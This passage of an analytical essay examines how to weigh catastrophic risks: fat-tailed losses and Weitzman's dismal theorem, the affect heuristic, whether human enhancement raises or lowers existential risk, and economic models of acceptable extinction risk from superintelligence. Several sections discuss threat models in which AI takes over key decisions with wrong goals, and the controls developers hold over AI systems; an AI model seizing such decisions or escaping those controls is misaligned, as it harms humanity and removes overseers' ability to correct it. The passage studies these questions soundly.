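Even when analysts agree on the probabilities, the expected loss can depend on the most extreme outcomes anyone can imagine. Suppose a technology has a 0.1 chance of causing a loss of 10 units, a 0.01 chance of a loss of 100, a 0.001 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss. An analyst who stops at a loss of 1,000 gets a total of 3, one who stops at a million gets 6, and one who never stops gets an infinite total.

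The speed at which the probabilities fall decides whether this happens. Here the first loss always has a probability of 0.1, and each later loss is ten times larger than the one before:

| Largest loss counted | Probability falls 100-fold each time | Falls 10-fold | Falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 million | 1.11 | 6 | 63 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 10 | 1,023 |

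An analyst can ignore the extremes in the first column of totals, but they account for almost all of the total in the last column, even though the probability of the largest loss there is only about 1 in 20 million. Nobody can observe the difference between that probability and the 1 in 10 billion in the middle column, and the doubts that Ord and colleagues raise apply to any estimate this small.

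Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Not knowing a distribution's mean and spread can fatten the tails of a forecast. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate both figures from only four observations, the chance that the next result lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about 1 in 100. The chance is higher because the analyst may have badly underestimated how much the quantity varies, even though the quantity itself varies no more than before.

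### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman turned this observation into a challenge to cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). He argued that when past experience cannot bound the possible damage narrowly enough, learning from the available data still leaves a fat tail. The expected benefit of protecting the future can then grow without limit, a result known as the "dismal theorem".

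A unit of consumption, such as food or shelter, set aside for people who may live after a disaster is worth more the less they have. On a common assumption, cutting a person's consumption to a tenth makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable, and cutting it to a hundredth makes it 10,000 times as valuable. If the first disaster has a 1 in 100 chance and the second a 1 in 10,000 chance, each adds 1 to the expected value of the reserved unit. If the pattern continues to a thousandth and beyond, each further disaster also adds 1, so the total grows without limit, as in the example of the losses. In Weitzman's distribution, the probabilities of extreme disasters fall even more slowly. On this reasoning, in the limit, society should be willing to give up almost everything it has now to pass one certain unit to the future.

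This conclusion needs several conditions:

- The probability of ever deeper collapses falls slowly enough.
- Consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero.
- The value of an extra unit rises without limit as it does.
- Somebody can reliably deliver the unit to people in the collapsed world.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special circumstances. He rejected the assumption about near-zero consumption because it implies that people would pay an unlimited amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin. In practice, people cross roads, and governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require governments to do nothing as the evidence of danger mounted. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, a fat tail need not justify more protection than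 a thin one.

The last condition is also open to challenge. If society could guarantee everyone one unit of consumption after a disaster, nobody could fall below that level, and a second unit would no longer be infinitely valuable. The theorem might therefore justify only limited protection. Weitzman put a limit on the worst loss and showed that the answer depends heavily on that limit. He defended the argument in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind it than to their technical form.

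The critics are right that an infinite answer cannot guide a decision. It would be especially unhelpful for AI, because proceeding and abstaining both carry some chance of extinction and nobody can spend without limit on preventing both. But Weitzman's simpler point still holds, that a cap on losses can determine the result and somebody has to choose the cap. For AI, the cap would be about eight billion lives on the person-affecting view and could be thousands of times higher on an impersonal view. For heritable editing, the cap depends on how many descendants might carry a harmful change before doctors detected it.

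An analyst should therefore state the cap and give the expected loss with and without the most extreme outcomes. The exact cap matters little if those outcomes contribute 5% of the total, but if they contribute 95%, the total mostly reflects an ethical judgement and a guess about a tiny probability, and readers need to know that. Some decision rules deliberately focus on the worst case, but they also require someone to specify it.

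### When hope lowers the estimate of danger

People's estimates of risk also depend on how they feel about the benefits. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the more beneficial someone thought a technology was, the less risky they thought it, and that this link followed from how favourably they viewed the technology overall. Among technologies in common use, we might expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, since people would have abandoned anything dangerous and useless.

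*The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) reports two studies that tested the explanation. In the first, some participants had to answer quickly, and their judgements of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed. In the second, the researchers gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, for example that nuclear power was highly beneficial. People's judgements of the other tended to shift too, although they had learned nothing about it. Finucane and colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for deriving both judgements from a general feeling of liking or dislike. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* explains that this saves effort because an overall impression is easier to call up than a list of pros and cons.

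The finding has held up fairly well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the information experiment in two larger studies with a stricter analysis, and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across three technologies. However, telling people that a technology had low benefits did not make them think it riskier, as it had in the original experiment.

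This means that a single bias can distort a cost-benefit analysis twice, by changing the estimates of both benefit and harm. Suppose a careful analyst would put the benefits of a technology at 100 units and the expected harm at 80, a net gain of 20. An enthusiast who raises the benefits by 20% and lowers the harm by 20% gets 120 − 64 = +56. A critic who does the opposite gets 80 − 96 = −16 and recommends against it. Both may be giving honest estimates. The time-pressure result suggests that the distortion will be worse when a company has to decide before a rival's launch.

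The practical remedy is to have one team list and estimate the benefits and a separate team do the same for the risks, with neither seeing the other's figures until both have finished. A third person then combines the results. The teams need the same list of options, the same baseline and the same assumptions about what the technology can do, or they will describe different futures. For example, their estimates can't be combined if the benefits team imagines an AI able to cure most diseases and the risk team imagines a better chatbot.

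In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AI's risks in May and June and its benefits in June and July, using scenarios of slow and rapid progress in both surveys. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The same panel had said that rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, so it expected rapid progress to bring both longer lives and more danger. But these are medians, so they don't show whether the individuals who expected the longest lives also expected the least danger.

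Having separate teams estimate benefits and risks can introduce a new bias if each team starts to argue for its side. A company might also assign its best people to the benefits team and give the risk team only a week. Both teams should therefore have similar time and resources, and each should explain its figures to an outside critic before anyone adds them up.

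## Whether greater intelligence raises or lowers the danger

If separate teams estimate benefits and risks, both will list greater intelligence, the first for faster vaccines and the second for deadlier pathogens. Its net effect on existential risk depends on whether it speeds up protective work more than dangerous work, and people who have studied the question disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

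### The case for moral improvement first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument that cleverer people would make the world more dangerous in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008). Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five steps before attacking them. In brief:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than equally great good.
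2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
3. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement exists.

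They used "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes as well as education. They thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

Invented figures show how the second and third steps work together. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy civilisation if they could. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.01%. If ten million do, the chance is 63%. Making such people ten times rarer would cut it to about 10%, so moral enhancement could be valuable without being perfect. But it would have to reach the people least likely to volunteer, which explains the call for compulsion.

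### Is harm really easier?

Persson and Savulescu illustrated the first step with the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where a gunman killed 32 people within minutes. They argued that hardly anyone gets the chance to save 32 lives that quickly. Harris calls this claim absurd. In December 2009, for example, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa tackled a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Once developed, a vaccine can also save people as fast as the disease kills them.

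Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that chances to rescue people are rare because they require a threat to avert, whereas any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years and required work in every country, but terrorists could start a global epidemic far more quickly by releasing the virus at major airports. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which anyone can bring down by removing a single card.

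Their argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. Millions of drivers could kill a crowd and almost none do, so the ease of an act doesn't reliably predict how often it happens. Ease matters most for an act that only one person has to commit once.

Harris's other objections are stronger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Harris argues that carelessness could also cause a catastrophe, and that moral enhancement would do little to prevent this, whereas cognitive enhancement might help. He also objects that waiting for moral enhancement would let people go on dying of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured, and would leave the world exposed to asteroids and new epidemics.

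Persson and Savulescu accept the point about carelessness and claim only that moral improvement is necessary. They say they do not want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since the search for moral enhancement may depend on it, and they ask why humanity cannot pursue both. This is a large concession, because if moral enhancement needs faster science, it cannot come first, and the choice is how much of any added intelligence to devote to it.

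The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes people morally better. Harris thinks prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which education and clearer reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and still fail to do it. Harris fears that biological treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend even an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only atrocious acts. They argue that it would protect victims and leave people extensive freedom.

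### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and thought it almost crazy to enter. If someone has $100,000 and the prize is $1,000, the expected value of entering is 0.02 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $100,000 = −$980. The comparison depends on the prize being small, but Fenton points out that people living with disease, disability or crop failure could gain a great deal from science. Declining to enhance might also be fatal, for instance if only more capable scientists could find a way to reverse climate change.

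Persson and Savulescu replied in the same journal in 2011 that their argument depends on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, rather than on the benefits being small. This shifts the dispute from the facts to the choice of decision rule but does not settle it, because there is a risk of catastrophe on both sides in Fenton's example.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a compromise in which regulators would first allow cognitive enhancement only for researchers developing moral enhancement. Once moral enhancement was safe and effective, everyone else would have to accept it before receiving cognitive enhancement. The plan could work for drugs or implants, which a regulator can ration by profession, but not for embryo selection, because nobody can know an embryo's future profession. The plan also assumes that the two kinds of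 enhancement are separate. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) disputes this, arguing that improving someone's thinking partly involves bringing about certain moral goods.

### A race between protection and danger

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that one breakthrough would protect humanity permanently, that another would destroy it, and that whichever comes first decides the outcome. Each has a constant chance of arriving in any short period, at rate p for protection and d for danger. When the first breakthrough arrives, the chance that it is the protective one is

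p ÷ (p + d).

If the rates are 1 and 2 per century, protection comes first 33% of the time. Enhancement multiplies each rate by some factor:

| Protection speeds up by | Danger speeds up by | Calculation | Protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no enhancement) | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 2) | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 2.4) | 38% |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 3) | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 ÷ (2 + 4) | 33% |

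Enhancement breaks even when the two factors are equal. Above that threshold, it makes humanity safer, however small the factors are. At the threshold, the odds stay the same, but the outcome arrives sooner. For example, if both rates double, the average wait for the first breakthrough falls from 33 years to 17.

Some dangers, such as asteroids and natural epidemics, do not speed up when people become more intelligent. Suppose these strike at a rate of 1 per century (far too high, but it makes the effect visible), dangerous breakthroughs come at 2 per century, and a protective breakthrough that guards against all of these dangers comes at 1 per century. The protective breakthrough then comes first 1 ÷ 4 = 25% of the time. If enhancement doubles the rates of both kinds of research, this rises to 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. The asteroids Harris mentions are therefore a reason to favour enhancement even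 if it speeds up dangerous and protective research equally.

The model's assumption that protection, once found, lasts forever is optimistic. Persson and Savulescu stress that nobody can guarantee lasting protection, whereas extinction is permanent. If humanity had to win three such races in a row, its chance would be under 4% without enhancement and under 6% with the favourable factors.

### Why cleverer people might reduce the risk from AI

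Benson-Tilsen has applied the question to AI in two essays on human intelligence amplification, a name for large increases in people's intelligence. The second, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, states its assumptions:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone unless somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI pursue what people actually want.
- Alignment is extremely difficult.
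- People will keep trying to build AGI unless their reasons for doing so disappear or they have very strong reasons to stop.
- AGI might well arrive within ten years, but it might also take many decades.
- Any advance towards AGI is bad.

The essay also assumes that enhancement is open to everyone and adds perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points. Its first assumption about AGI is far more pessimistic than the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Someone who thinks AGI is probably safe could count faster AI research as a benefit, which would change the analysis completely.

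In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives the reasons for expecting enhancement to help. One is the reversal test, which here rests on the observation that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would lower existential risk. He does not regard this as proof. The second essay also gives a possible counterargument, which is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are and might not keep up with a rapid change.

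He also expects enhancement to bring abundance. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. This might weaken public support for AGI, but a company racing its rivals for profit would still have a motive to build it.

His most interesting argument starts from the same premise as Persson and Savulescu's, that doing harm is easier than doing good, but reaches the opposite conclusion. A surgeon needs far more knowledge than someone who merely cuts a patient open. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas, and extra intelligence should help most where ideas are scarce. AGI adds a further difficulty. Developers who don't care about safety can learn from one failed system after another, but those who want a safe AGI have to get the first real one right, mainly by theory.

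Greater intelligence can raise some dangers and lower others. If many people already know how to cause a disaster, extra intelligence adds little to the threat and may help someone find a defence. But if that knowledge is just out of reach, extra intelligence may let thousands of people acquire it. Building AGI is closer to the second case, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

### Why they might increase it

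*HIA and X-risk part 2* sorts AI research into "Red", which scales up proven ideas in expensive data centres, and "Blue", which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more directly, because Blue research depends on difficult ideas and appeals to people who enjoy technical puzzles. It is also harder to regulate, since a government can find a giant data centre but not a theorist with a laptop. Red research would gain indirectly, because its money and prestige would help attract enhanced people.

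Alignment research may benefit less than AI development from the same talent. AI developers can test many ideas at once on systems that already partly work, and they can often combine a new training method with existing designs. Alignment researchers may be unable to observe the worst problems until an AGI exists, and each has to understand many known obstacles before contributing. Making many people moderately smarter might therefore help AI development more than alignment, which mainly needs a few exceptionally able people.

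Regulation would speed up even less. It depends on explaining the danger, negotiating, and giving people time to absorb what they hear, and most of those people are already alive and would get little or no enhancement. In the race model, suppose that half of the protective rate comes from regulation that does not speed up, and that enhancement doubles everything else. The chance that protection comes first then falls from 33% to (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1.5 + 4), or 27%. Enhancement would be harmful in this case even though it helped alignment researchers as much as AI developers.

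Benson-Tilsen also compares humanity to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. This is close to Persson and Savulescu's worry, although he still expects enhancement to lower the risk overall. He wrote the second essay as an exercise in doubting his own view. He thinks some of its arguments are wrong or overstated, but says others make him hesitate.

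### Would enhanced people be safer than AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt in AI development to enhance human researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that present researchers cannot reliably tell when they have solved alignment, and that an AI clever enough to solve it for them would already be dangerous. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, adds that such people might design better treaties and institutions.

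They describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent people share the basic motives of others. They acknowledge that an enhanced group might try to seize power, but think this risk is manageable if the group's members are visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge (2025) thinks this is much too optimistic, and imagines companies producing enhanced people on the scale of today's spending on data centres. At about $100,000 each, $1 trillion a year would pay for 10 million births a year. Society would soon depend on these people, and humans are known to deceive, betray and pursue power.

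Developers also have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. They can read much of its reasoning, pause it, restore an earlier version, test copies under different conditions and edit it. They need to align only one model before copying it, whereas every enhanced person would be different. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about twenty years. Millidge concludes that if people cannot align AI despite these advantages, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

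However, most ordinary people never kill anyone, even though nobody can pause or edit them either, so control is not the only source of safety. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that modestly changed humans would probably keep fairly good values. They would grow up in many families and countries, so no single company would control them, and institutions would have time to adapt. A commenter on the reply suggests that it would be fine if 1% of them were psychopaths, because the rest could restrain those few. By contrast, a flaw in an AI could appear in every copy.

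That comment is reassuring only if restraint works. If 1% were psychopaths, 10 million births a year would include 100,000 exceptionally clever psychopaths, and Persson and Savulescu argue that one person may eventually be enough to cause a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a modestly enhanced team of researchers, which is a much smaller risk than Millidge's new population. A small programme could choose adults who had proved trustworthy, though it could not confidently select embryos for trustworthiness.

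### Would they arrive in time?

Even if enhanced people were safe and helpful, they could arrive too late. Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the children to need at least 20 more to grow up, plus time to solve anything, for a total of 40 to 50 years. According to a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in 5 to 10 years, but the children would still need time to mature.

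With the earlier rates of 1 and 2 per century, the chance that neither breakthrough has happened after 40 years is e^(−3 × 0.4), or 30%. Enhancement that takes effect at that point can help only in those cases. If it speeds up protection by a factor of 1.5 and danger by a factor of 1.2, the overall chance that protection comes first rises by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5 if enhancement took effect immediately. If it takes effect after 25 years, the gain is 2.4 points.

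Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot win a race against AI companies, so they want the halt first. Suppose a halt cut the danger by 90% for 40 years while protective work continued at its usual pace. Protection would come first 52% of the time without enhancement and 56% with it. Enhancement would help about twice as much as it does without a halt, but most of the improvement would come from the halt itself.

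### Evidence that could settle the sign

Natural dangers aside, enhancement helps only if it speeds up protective work more than dangerous work, so the most useful evidence compares the two directly. Another comment on Benson-Tilsen's second essay says that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 (later comments give lower estimates) and that almost none of them work on AI risk. This is weak evidence on its own, because very few of them build AI either. Better evidence would show whether exceptionally intelligent people are more over-represented in AI development or in safety research, and whether that changes as warnings about AI become better known.

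Researchers could also measure how much each field gains from extra intelligence. AI systems already assist with AI development and alignment research, so researchers could compare how much faster each has become. For biological weapons, they could give volunteers the same assistance with harmless stand-ins for two tasks, making a pathogen and detecting one, and see which improved more. If the assistance mainly helped novices with the stand-in for making a pathogen, that would support Persson and Savulescu.

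Studies of siblings could show whether more intelligent people are more altruistic or less violent when family background is held constant. But sibling data would be of little use for predicting how people with the largest enhancements would behave. Evidence about their behavior could come only from the first of them to grow up.

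## Putting benefits and risks on one scale

The benefits and risks of superintelligence come in different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. For example, someone might expect superintelligence to bring longer lives and higher incomes but also a 5% chance of extinction. Economists and philosophers have built models that put such benefits and risks on one scale. Each model yields a break-even threshold, which is the probability of extinction at which building superintelligence and doing without it are equally good.

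The published thresholds range from 97% down to about 1 in 100,000 because the models rest on different assumptions about the value of longer lives, greater wealth and future people. The range doesn't reflect disagreement about how dangerous AI is, since the danger is the unknown that the models solve for.

### A scale of life-years

Bostrom counts years of life for people now alive. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes people have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, the average person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400.

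If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years when

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 0.97.

Launching therefore raises average life expectancy unless the risk is above 97%. The general formula also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the hazard rate without superintelligence, meaning the chance per year that a living person dies, and m₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ after the launch. When the hazard rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 ÷ m, so the formula gives 97% again if q₀ and q₁ are equal.

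Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, as might happen if ageing proved incurable. People would then live for another 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

Discounting matters almost as much. In his work on timing, Bostrom sometimes counts a year of life 3% less for each year it lies in the future. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to both hazard rates. The first column below has no discounting, and the second applies the 3% rate to the same choice.

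| After a successful launch | Threshold, no discounting | Threshold, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 more years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 more years | 33% | 15% |
| 60 more years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |

In the model, 1,400 years of life are also exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics. Someone with those preferences would accept the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.5. Without discounting, their threshold would be 93%. Someone who held out for a tenfold gain would have a threshold of 66%. Anyone who would refuse the coin flip no matter how many years they could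 win must have a threshold below 50%.

### Objections to the 97%

Doubting the life-extension premise lowers the threshold less than one might expect. The obvious objection is that the argument relies almost entirely on this premise. No medicine has ever stopped ageing, and a superintelligence that could stop it might not do so. But if there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400 years, and it would otherwise bring 60, the expected figure is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60 = 194 years, and the threshold is still 79%. Most of those expected years come from the unlikely case, so this total also depends on an extreme outcome nobody has observed.

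Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but years beyond that add little. He replies that people associate old age with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful superintelligence would presumably relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but much weaker evidence about the value of a person's thousandth year.

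People also care about more than their own survival. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that someone can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. Bostrom answers that the effects of concern for relatives could roughly cancel, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers.

This answer covers love for particular people, but not the wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom acknowledges such preferences in a footnote but leaves them out of the calculation. If someone values humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life, the threshold becomes 1 − 140 ÷ 1,500, or 91%, when success brings 1,400 years. When success brings 60 years, the threshold is 1 − 140 ÷ 160, or 12.5%. The objection is therefore much more serious for someone who expects modest benefits.

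### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts future people, so the threshold depends on what superintelligence would do for them.

Suppose a trillion more people will be born if humanity survives, each living for 73 years, and superintelligence would make no difference to their lives. Together they would live 73 trillion years. The eight billion people alive now would live another 0.32 trillion years without superintelligence and 11.2 trillion with it. The threshold is 1 − 73.32 ÷ 84.2, or 13%. With 100 trillion future people, it falls to 0.15%.

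If superintelligence would give the trillion future people 1,400 years each as well, the threshold rises to about 95%, because never building it would deprive them of almost as much as extinction would. The impersonal view can therefore favor building superintelligence, but it counts heavily against haste, since future people lose little if the technology arrives a century late and everything if it kills humanity first. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on an impersonal view if they lowered existential risk.

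The 97% figure shows only that, for people now alive and on the stated assumptions, launching would give a higher life expectancy than never launching. It does not show that society should accept that level of risk. Someone facing a 50% risk might do far better by waiting for it to fall, a possibility that Bostrom's fuller models take into account. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing.

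The threshold is also for the chance of extinction, not the chance that AI has the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly criticizes economic models for assuming that such an AI would cause harm without asking what incentives it would have. If misaligned AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise left people no worse off, a 33% threshold for extinction would permit a 67% chance of misalignment. But survivors might be much worse off under an AI they could not control, and that harm would not be measured by counting life-years.

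### How much is extra wealth worth?

Economists usually expect AI to make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it is used. Jones describes the 1% figure as "completely made up". A planner decides how many years to run the AI.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of everyone dying is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption,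 because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter. The results are very different:

- With γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
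- With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years. Consumption grows by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.

If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption and the planner never switches the AI on in either case.

The caution at γ = 2 arises because wealth can improve life only up to a limit. If today's average consumption is set to 1, the value of a year at consumption c in Jones's model is 7 − 1 ÷ c. That value is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth could make life more than a sixth better than it is now.

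Jones's second model uses this to find the largest one-off risk worth taking at launch. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 − 6 ÷ 7, or 14%, if consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the threshold to about 7%. The model gives these thresholds:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rate halved |
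|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the result, as the last column shows. Jones says that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so the gain from longer lives does not shrink as people get richer. In his model, the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, and each future year counts for 1% less than the one before. The discounted length of a life therefore rises from 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. That gain would justify an existential risk of 25% even if nobody became richer.

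Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people born later, and his results show the same split as the example of the trillion future people. When he gives the future more weight, the threshold at γ = 2 with infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Part of that increase occurs because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the number of births each year is fixed and everyone's lifespan doubles, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk.

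An average also hides disagreement between rich and poor. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption and would start the AI even at a 2% annual risk. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 years of their own consumption and would refuse even at 1%, so a single global decision would override one of them.

### A model in which the answer is often no

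Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In their model, disaster requires such AI to arrive, take over the important decisions, and either have the wrong goals from the start or fail to correct its goals later. With invented probabilities of 80% for arrival, 50% for takeover, 20% for wrong goals and 10% for a later failure, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 11%.

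They then ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would tolerate. In their main case, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%. If γ is 1, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. If γ is 2, which they consider more realistic, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. With γ = 2, the planner would even reject AI that was certain to cause extinction in 300 years, and would never build AI whose danger kept increasing as the economy grew.

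The gap comes from an assumption about how good life is now, not from γ, since Jones used the same γ and got a threshold of several per cent. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results match a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 2, present life is then 99.998% as good as life with infinite wealth, so almost no risk could be worth taking. That starting level also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on how American policymakers value lives, is six. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to about 8%. Their finding that a planner would often refuse to build the technology is therefore much weaker than it looks, though an 8% threshold would still rule out a gamble that many AI researchers think they are taking.

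The value of γ is disputed. Growiec and Prettner say that estimates tend to be above 1. In his slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, infers a range of about 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value people place on their lives rises with income. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones prefers higher values because he finds that conclusion unappealing, which amounts to choosing the assumption by its result.

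### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government that cannot stop AI may still be able to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much spending on safety is worthwhile.

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk and is about $10 million in American policy. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On that scale, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of around 0.3%.

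The amount worth spending also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and wide ranges for the other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

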